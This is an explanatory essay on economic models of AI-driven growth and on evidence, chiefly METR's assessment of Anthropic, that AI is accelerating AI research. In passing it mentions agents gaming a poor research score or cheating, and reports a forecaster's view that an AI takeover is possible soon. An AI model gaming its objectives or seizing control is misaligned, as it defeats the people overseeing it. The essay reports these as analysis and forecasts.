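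The model explains why growth could stay so steady. As machines improve at a fixed set of tasks, the output of those tasks becomes plentiful and further improvement is worth less, so the economy has to keep automating new tasks just to grow at the same rate.

### The evidence that σ is below 1

Jones and Tonetti give two reasons for setting σ at 0.3. First, many economists have estimated how easily capital as a whole replaces labour as a whole, and almost all of them found elasticities below 1. A review of these studies suggests an average of 0.3, while two recent papers put it between 0.4 and 0.7. Second, these estimates should be too high for σ because they include the effect of companies switching tasks from people to machines.

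The other reason is that computing's share of income has fallen, even though a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, companies would have used so much more of it as it got cheaper that its share would have risen. The share did rise in the late 1990s, from about 3.7% to 4.3%, but it has since fallen to 3.0%. Computing became so cheap that its total value shrank relative to everything else, as the formula predicts when σ is below 1.

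This is good evidence about the economy as a whole in the past, but a laboratory could have a higher or lower σ, and AI could change it. In *AI, scale and task-based theories of automation*, Lashkari, Li and colleagues studied AI that interprets images, and accounted for the fixed cost of training a system for each task. In their model, the elasticity between labour and AI starts above 1 and falls below it as automation spreads. This elasticity isn't quite the same quantity as σ, but its fall suggests that a single constant may describe AI poorly.

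### Two simulations of future growth

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti added research to the model. The economy spends part of its output on research, which produces ideas that improve machines. Better machines then take over more tasks, including research tasks, and so help produce still more ideas. This feedback speeds up growth, while the tasks that people still do slow it down.

In one simulation, AI continues the historical pattern of private business. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than with steady growth. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they did in the computer industry, about 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people do. Growth starts at 4.2% and nears 10% by 2040. Income then reaches infinity shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

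These figures come from a March 2026 version that Jones and Tonetti labelled preliminary, and the results have changed several times. In February, according to a seminar summary by Balsinde (2026), they attributed about half of past growth to automation and expected explosive growth to take 75 years. By May, the fast simulation reached 13% growth in 2040, according to slides by Jones, while the slow one had hardly changed. Jones and Tonetti released the paper through the National Bureau of Economic Research on 23 November.

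Later versions also seem to use a lower σ. The blogger Bayesian Investor gives it as 0.2, and Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, quotes a result from the paper that fits this value: if tasks worth 1% of the economy became ten times less productive, output would immediately fall by 68%. The formula gives that fall when σ is 0.2, but only 39% when σ is 0.3. A tenfold improvement in the same tasks would raise output by less than 1%.

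### Automating most tasks and automating all of them

The difference between the simulated futures depends mostly on the last few tasks. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes. Output then rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

| Share of the economy automated | Output if σ = 0.3 | Output if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
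| 2% (roughly the share of software) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times |
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 100 times |
| 100% | no limit | no limit |

Automating 95% of the economy makes people much richer once, but growth then slows to the rate at which people improve at the remaining 5%. Jones and Tonetti assume this rate is 0.5% a year, a figure they chose by judgement. Their examples of work that may need people for decades include running a kindergarten classroom and rewiring a renovated building.

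Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), had earlier asked whether AI could lead to unlimited growth if it took over research as well as production. Their model allows explosive growth if machines take over every task in both, because machines can then produce more machines, and the ideas that improve them, without waiting for people.

A rough calculation with Jones and Tonetti's starting values illustrates this. Suppose machines do everything and are worth 2.5 years of output. Each year, the economy invests 20% of its output in new machines, and 5% of existing machines wear out. The stock of machines, and therefore output, grows by 20/2.5 − 5 = 3% a year. If new ideas double what each machine produces, the machines are worth only 1.25 years of output, and growth rises to 20/1.25 − 5 = 11%. More output pays for more research, which raises growth again.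 When people are still essential, extra machines add less and less, so growth doesn't speed up in this way.

Infinite income is impossible, so the model must stop being accurate before it reaches that point. Conversable Economist notes that AI won't create more land or natural resources. But growth could become very fast before such limits mattered.

Past automation was always partial, so the historical record can't show what full automation would do. This makes it less useful for forecasting. In Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation, growth over the next 75 years is almost identical whether machines eventually take over every task or people always keep 3% of them.

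### Ideas becoming harder to find

Even if automation speeds up research, each new idea may take more research than the last. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that keeping up Moore's law takes far more researchers than it once did. They found the same pattern in farming and medicine. For the US economy as a whole, they calculated that research effort has to double about every 13 years to keep growth constant.

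Jones and Tonetti base their research equation on this work. In it, the growth rate of ideas is proportional to research effort divided by the cube of the number of ideas already found. Suppose AI suddenly makes research eight times as productive while effort stays constant. Ideas at first grow eight times as fast. By the time their number has doubled, the same growth rate takes 2³ = 8 times as much effort, so growth has fallen back to its original rate. If ideas were growing by 1% a year before the speedup, growth returns to that rate after about 29 years.

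A single large speedup therefore brings a long burst of faster progress but no permanent increase in its rate. A permanent increase would require research to keep getting faster. Until now, much of the extra research effort has come from hiring more people. Clancy (2026), in *What if we could automate invention?*, points out that population growth is slowing, and that economic growth could eventually stop if ideas also keep getting harder to find. Some automation may therefore only make up for slower growth in the number of researchers.

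### The time organisations need to change

A new machine may also do little until the organisation around it changes. The economic historian Paul David described the best-known case in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. Early adopters of electricity often replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts.

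The larger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange the machines in the order the work was done, in lighter, single-storey buildings. But owners had little reason to abandon old factories that still made money. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories in 1900 and about half in 1920. Manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations opened.

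Telephone switching took even longer. Operators at the US telephone company AT&T once connected every call by hand, choosing a free line and plugging in a cable. *Organizational Frictions and Increasing Returns to Automation*, by James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, describes how machines replaced them. Inventors had built automatic switches by the 1890s, but AT&T began using them widely only around 1920 and replaced its last manual switchboards in the late 1970s. The company had built much of its business around the operators, and it had to adapt customers' telephones, phone numbers, billing and other parts of the business before the switches could work well.

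Research organisations can face the same delay. A laboratory that can read its data in an hour but still chooses experiments at a monthly meeting will gain little until it chooses them more often. Unlike a permanent weak link, this kind of delay only postpones the gain.

Such delays are one reason to expect AI to improve much faster than the economy grows. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) think an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but they consider economic growth of 4–5% a year a more reasonable guess for the next 10 to 15 years than 10% or more. Economists at the US Federal Reserve found little sign that AI had affected national productivity by mid-2026. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) attribute the recent pickup in productivity to older causes and report that most firms use AI lightly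 or not at all.

### What critics dispute

Most critics accept that weak links exist but doubt that they will last as long as the model implies. Bayesian Investor argues that AI has broken the historical trend because its learning now carries over from one task to another, and that this would barely show in data ending between 2017 and 2023. Bayesian Investor expects robots that can do general physical work around 2030 and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Once the remaining bottlenecks are things like energy instead of human labour, the low σ would no longer tie growth to slowly improving people. Much of this disagreement is about how soon robots will arrive, which can't be settled with the model.

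Critics also object to the fixed list of tasks. Jones and Tonetti treat a new technology as a new way to do an old task, so a satellite-guided tractor is a new way to till soil. But a new technology can also make a task unnecessary, as electronic detectors did with the scanning of bubble-chamber film. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, argue that the economy also keeps creating tasks that people do better than machines. If those tasks are essential, they could become new weak links.

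Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also objects that in the model, ideas improve all tasks at once, while real companies have strong incentives to work on whatever is holding them back. Engineers and scientists often do this, as IBM did with FORTRAN II and biologists did with Autofinish. Drug companies are a counterexample, because they have little incentive to develop better disease models.

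Coey also doubts that the research equation will stay the same. AI may help scientists find and combine earlier work, which would make new ideas less hard to find as old ones accumulate. AI systems that work like extra employees could relieve the shortage of human labour directly. The model also has only one stock of ideas, so a better way to train AI has the same effect as a better way to grow wheat. This means the model can't represent AI research that specifically speeds up AI research.

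Jones became a paid employee of Anthropic on 30 June 2026, according to a disclosure in the Chinese translation of his essay, *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026). The company first approached him after he had finished the essay, and he forecasts much slower growth than the 10–15% a year that its chief executive has suggested AI could bring.

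## Whether the history carries over to AI research and development

A single AI agent can already write code, run an experiment, read the results and draft the paper, whereas economic models usually treat automation as many separate machines that each take over particular tasks. AI companies also use such agents to build the next generation of agents. Many forecasters therefore expect AI research and development (AI R&D) to avoid what happened with FORTRAN, Phred and mass drug screening, where one step sped up and another then held up the work.

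### Why AI R&D might be different

Earlier tools could not be reassigned to the next bottleneck. Phred read DNA traces quickly but could not choose which reads to make next, so people had to write a second program, Autofinish, to do that. If AI agents speed up coding and code review becomes the bottleneck, a company can assign more agents to review the same day. Agents can also look for the bottleneck themselves by timing each step.

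Progress in AI can also speed up further AI progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the company's history into stages. Until 2023 its staff wrote their own code, and for the next two years they copied short pieces from chatbots. In 2025 and 2026 agents began editing whole files, and they now run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. In the last stage, dated only "20XX?", Claude would continuously improve itself.

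Chip design has long had feedback of this kind. Designers run layout software on chips that earlier layout software helped to design, yet the pace of Moore's law held steady rather than increasing. But a faster chip speeds up only the computing part of chip design, whereas a better AI model could speed up almost every task in AI research. A company can also copy a new model to thousands of machines at once, while new chips have to be manufactured first.

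### What stays scarce

One reason to expect the history to carry over is that AI research depends on experiment compute, the computing power that researchers use to test ideas. To find out whether a new training method works, someone has to train models with it. If AI produces ideas ten times faster and a company has the same number of chips, most of the ideas will have to wait to be tested, much as hypotheses in biology do now. AI can get more out of the same compute by choosing experiments well, as Claude did in TasteVal, but it still needs to run experiments.

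Training the final model also takes time. Suppose a company needs six months for each new model and spends the last three months on a single large training run. Even instant research would then only double the pace, unless the company shortened the run or overlapped it with work on the next model.

The goals of AI research are also often unclear. A company wants models that are useful and safe, and no quick score captures either, so someone has to decide what to measure and which results matter. If agents optimise a poor score, they may make many changes that raise it without helping users, or find ways to cheat.

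These arguments don't show how large the effect is. AI might take over the judgement too, and companies are buying more chips every year. Researchers have tried to measure the effect, first on individual programmers and then on whole companies.

### Trials and surveys of programmers

The best-known randomised trial of AI coding tools found that they slowed people down. In early 2025, METR gave 16 experienced open-source programmers 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and decided at random which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

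That result is now out of date, because the tools were several generations older than today's. METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and summarised the new data in its *February 2026 progress report*. Programmers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, although the 95% confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took about 4% less. METR thought both figures probably understated the time saved, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI and kept the tasks on which they expected it to help most out of the trial.

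Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's judgement of their own speed. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, technical workers typically said AI made them three times as fast but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. Speed can rise more than value because people spend some of the time saved on tasks that were barely worth doing. The same workers estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's staff gave lower estimates than other participants, perhaps because they knew how badly the programmers in the first trial had misjudged their own speed.

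AI companies have relied on similar surveys. In a February 2026 report that used a survey of its staff, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and agreed with this conclusion, but found that the survey provided little evidence for it because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. The report had also counted a missing answer as a "no". According to METR, it also overlooked the possibility that research could speed up a great deal before AI automated all of it.

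### METR's assessment of Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff later worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed the company's data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, but they didn't try out the unreleased models themselves.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

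The interval makes the estimate look more certain than it is. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions, such as how the difficulty of the test questions varies, gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that other companies might tune their models more closely to the tests.

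If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, as METR guessed, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.7 times the old one. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but thought causes other than AI had probably contributed a lot in late 2025.

Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest cause. In informal emoji polls on the company's chat system, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, but METR gave these answers little weight.

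The people METR interviewed also said that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though staff saw "signs of life" that it soon might (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR found no bottleneck holding back progress, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR saw no obvious one for the next year.

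Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the details on bottlenecks and METR's estimates of progress in algorithms. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to verify, but said the details could help competitors go faster. METR took no payment, though it got free access to Anthropic's models. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague had reviewed that person's work.

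In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two, but in its private report it said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

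### Another explanation for the faster pace

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests that reasoning training, rather than AI doing research, may explain why Anthropic's scores on the public version of the index began rising faster in late 2025. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which learn through large-scale trial and error to work through problems before answering. Nobody credited AI agents with that change, because the agents of the time weren't good enough. Anthropic's scores didn't speed up in 2024 but did so by a similar amount in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later.

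The large jump in ability with Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026 also seems to have come from people. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, which examines the jump, quotes Anthropic's statement that the gains the company could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". Anthropic had interviewed the people involved but kept the details of the advance secret.

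METR's estimate could still be right despite both points, because it concerns what was keeping progress fast in October 2026, and METR accepts that other causes mattered a year earlier. But the scores alone can't show which account is correct, since a steeper straight line would result from either a one-off improvement in training methods that kept producing gains or a constant amount of help from AI. The evidence that persuaded METR is mostly in the redacted part, so the figure of 80% is a judgement by people who saw more than the public did.

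### From twice the pace to ten times the uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. This speedup, called researcher uplift, is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they do with it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that an uplift of four means the company would be equally well off if its staff lost all their AI tools but did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking.

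*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineers at a leading company 1.6 times as fast, but made the company's overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. It argues that the overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of the labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms are responsible for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress. The rest comes from more training compute and data.

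Cotra runs the same reasoning backwards, from the company's speed to the researchers'. The argument has four steps, each with its own assumption:

1. **AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress.** This takes METR's central estimate at face value and credits nearly all of the acceleration to AI.
2. **Training compute kept growing at its old rate.** Algorithms must then have improved more than twice as fast. If they normally account for 60% of progress, the other 40% goes on as before, so 0.4 + 0.6x = 2 and x is about 2.7. Cotra's own range is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because both the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.
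3. **Labour and experiment compute matter equally, with an elasticity of substitution of 1.** The pace of research is then proportional to the square root of labour times compute. If compute keeps growing as before, the increase in labour has to be the square of the speedup, or 4 to 9 times.
4. **Ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.** The company hires people no faster than before, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra guesses that the uplift is now about 10.

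Squaring makes the answer very sensitive to the starting figure. The table applies the second and third steps to the range of METR's estimates, assuming that algorithms normally account for 60% of progress:

| Overall pace compared with before | Pace of better algorithms | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.5 times | 2.3 |
| 1.4 times | 1.7 times | 2.8 |
| 2 times | 2.7 times | 7.1 |
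| 3 times | 4.3 times | 19 |

METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or by 3, so the data fit anything from a modest uplift to an enormous one. Cotra calls the estimate of 10 very uncertain and notes that it is close to the 12 in Anthropic's staff polls. The polls are weak support, because the programmers in METR's trial badly misjudged their own speed.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic also reported that each contributor added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In July, METR researcher Thomas Kwa worked out what this implies about uplift. The analysis was his own, and others at METR disagreed with it.

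Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. With an elasticity of 1 between coding and other work, the uplift is the increase in code raised to the power of coding's share of the time:

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The elasticity hardly affects the uplift, which is 2.75 if the elasticity is 0.5 and 2.91 if it is 2. At 0.5, researchers move their time to whatever is holding them up and spend only 17% of it on coding, so they must code about 23 times faster to produce eight times as much code. At 2, they spend 83% of their time coding, so they only need to code 4.8 times faster.

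The same calculation is evidence against very strong bottlenecks within a researcher's own job. An elasticity of 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti used for the whole economy, would imply that Anthropic's researchers code 114 times faster and spend 3.5% of their time coding, which Kwa finds implausible.

Lines of code are a weak measure of output, because AI may need more of them to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, ten programmers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code on tasks that allowed AI. If a middle value of 1.83 applied at Anthropic, the real increase there would be about 4.4 times, and the uplift would be roughly 2. People may also ask AI for programs they hardly need. Kwa gives examples from METR, including a diagram of how the tasks in a project depend on each other. He settled on an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone.

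Kwa's estimate is a quarter of Cotra's, but it covers only coding and is several months older. Code output had been rising fast, from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026. If AI also made the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times faster, the uplift would be 3.2. Reaching 10 by October would still require AI to help a great deal with work other than coding.

### Engineering and research judgement

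In April 2026, AI seemed to help mainly with engineering. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, which Kwa quotes, described the speedup as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment" and well short of doubling overall progress. This doesn't contradict Kwa's estimate, because he measures researchers' speed, while Anthropic was describing the whole company's pace, which also depends on computing power.

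Kwa cites a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that gives labour slightly more weight than compute. By that formula, an uplift of 2.8 multiplies the overall pace by only 1.8, and doubling the pace takes an uplift of about 3.5. The table above puts the uplift needed for a doubling at 7.1, mainly because it also allows for the part of progress that comes from training compute.

The rise in AECI doesn't show how far AI's research judgement has improved since then. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that the index tracks tasks with checkable answers, and that METR warned the acceleration might not extend to less well-defined work. A model could solve many more test problems and still be no better at deciding which result to follow up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,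 Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### Whether labour can replace experiment compute

Forecasts of what happens next depend heavily on the third step of Cotra's argument. If researchers with AI can make up for a shortage of experiment compute, more AI labour will keep speeding up research; otherwise, the gains will soon run out.

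In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in those years, so changes in the companies' mix of compute and labour should show how easily one replaces the other. Their first estimate of the elasticity was about 2.6, which means labour and compute are good substitutes.

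The second estimate was about zero. It assumes that researchers learn mainly from experiments close in size to the largest current models. Those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive, even though each calculation became cheaper. Under this assumption, the same history implies that companies need labour and compute in nearly fixed proportions.

These two estimates lead to very different forecasts. Suppose labour and compute start out equally important and AI makes researchers ten times faster. Research then speeds up about 4.6 times if the elasticity is 2.6, and not at all if it is zero. Ten years of data from four companies is too little to decide between the estimates. The answer depends on whether small experiments are a good guide to large models. Researchers disagree about that, and it may differ from one idea to the next.

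METR's assessment offers a new test of the most pessimistic view, that compute is a strong bottleneck. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that if this were true, faster labour could not have doubled the pace while compute grew at its usual rate. The arithmetic supports him. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, even infinitely fast researchers could only double the pace of research on algorithms, but METR's central estimate implies that it rose 2.7 times. With an elasticity of 0.7, that increase is possible, but researchers would have to be about 15 times faster.

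This argument works only if AI labour caused the acceleration. If Anthropic was mostly catching up with reasoning training, the faster pace is weak evidence about the elasticity. Davidson himself thinks compute could still become a bottleneck later, and always considered that the most plausible version of the bottleneck argument. Some algorithms also show their value only in very large models, so researchers may not find them until they have enough compute to train such models.

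The supply of experiment compute isn't fixed either. Kwa estimates that it grows about threefold a year. Todd (2026) notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that revenue pays for chips, and that leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025. If better models keep raising revenue, AI will indirectly relieve the shortage, though chip factories and power stations still take years to build.

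### The returns to research effort

The other disputed quantity is how quickly ideas become harder to find in AI. Researchers describe it with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. Software that is twice as efficient gets the same result from half the computing power.

When people do the research, better software doesn't create more researchers, so progress stays steady even if r is high. Once AI does the research, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling of efficiency then takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1.

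The table shows how long ten doublings, or a roughly thousandfold improvement, would take if the first took four months. It assumes that AI does all the research and that experiment compute is never a constraint:

| r | Change in the time for each doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 98 months |
| 1 | none | 40 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 25 months |
| 1.9 | 28% shorter | 14 months |

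Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Parker Whitfill estimate that r is between about 1.2 and 1.9, which would mean accelerating progress. Jones and Tonetti's research equation implies a far lower value, about a third, for ideas in the economy as a whole. This difference helps explain why AI researchers expect so much more from feedback than economists do. But nobody has directly measured total research effort at AI companies, so the inputs to estimates like Ho and Whitfill's are rough.

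Experiment compute could also cancel the advantage. Let w be the weight of labour in research, and let a be the number of times AI labour doubles when software efficiency doubles once. Progress accelerates on a fixed supply of chips if

a × w × r > 1

The table above used 1 for both a and w. If labour and experiment compute are equally important, w is 0.5, and the range of 1.2 to 1.9 falls to 0.6 to 0.95. Each doubling would then take longer than the last. However, better software makes AI researchers more capable as well as more numerous. If a is 2, the product returns to between 1.2 and 1.9.

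Davidson reads METR's assessment in the same three stages. He now thinks that improved models add much more research labour than he had believed, which raises *a*. He has changed his view only slightly on how far labour helps without more compute, and he thinks the returns to effort are a little better than he had assumed. He concludes that the question "could go either way". Even without acceleration, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster.

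### What researchers expect

Before METR's assessment, few forecasters expected AI to speed up progress so much so soon. Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the fastest forecast on Lifland and colleagues' team, had given a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's whole research staff would exist before 2029. The team now thinks Anthropic's speedup from AI is five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario, which many readers had considered extreme.

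Others have changed their forecasts by different amounts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him, expects superintelligence by 2030. Cotra thinks superintelligence would arrive within a year if the current trend continued.

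These forecasters read one another's work and are reacting to the same assessment, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently. In August and September 2025, before the recent acceleration, Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed a broader group of 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Almost all expected AI to go from assisting researchers to working on its own, but they disagreed about what would follow. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the companies.

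Company researchers see unreleased models and know how their colleagues use them. They also work where AI helps most and have a financial interest in its success. University researchers have less of this information and less financial interest, so their disagreement with company researchers doesn't show which group is right.
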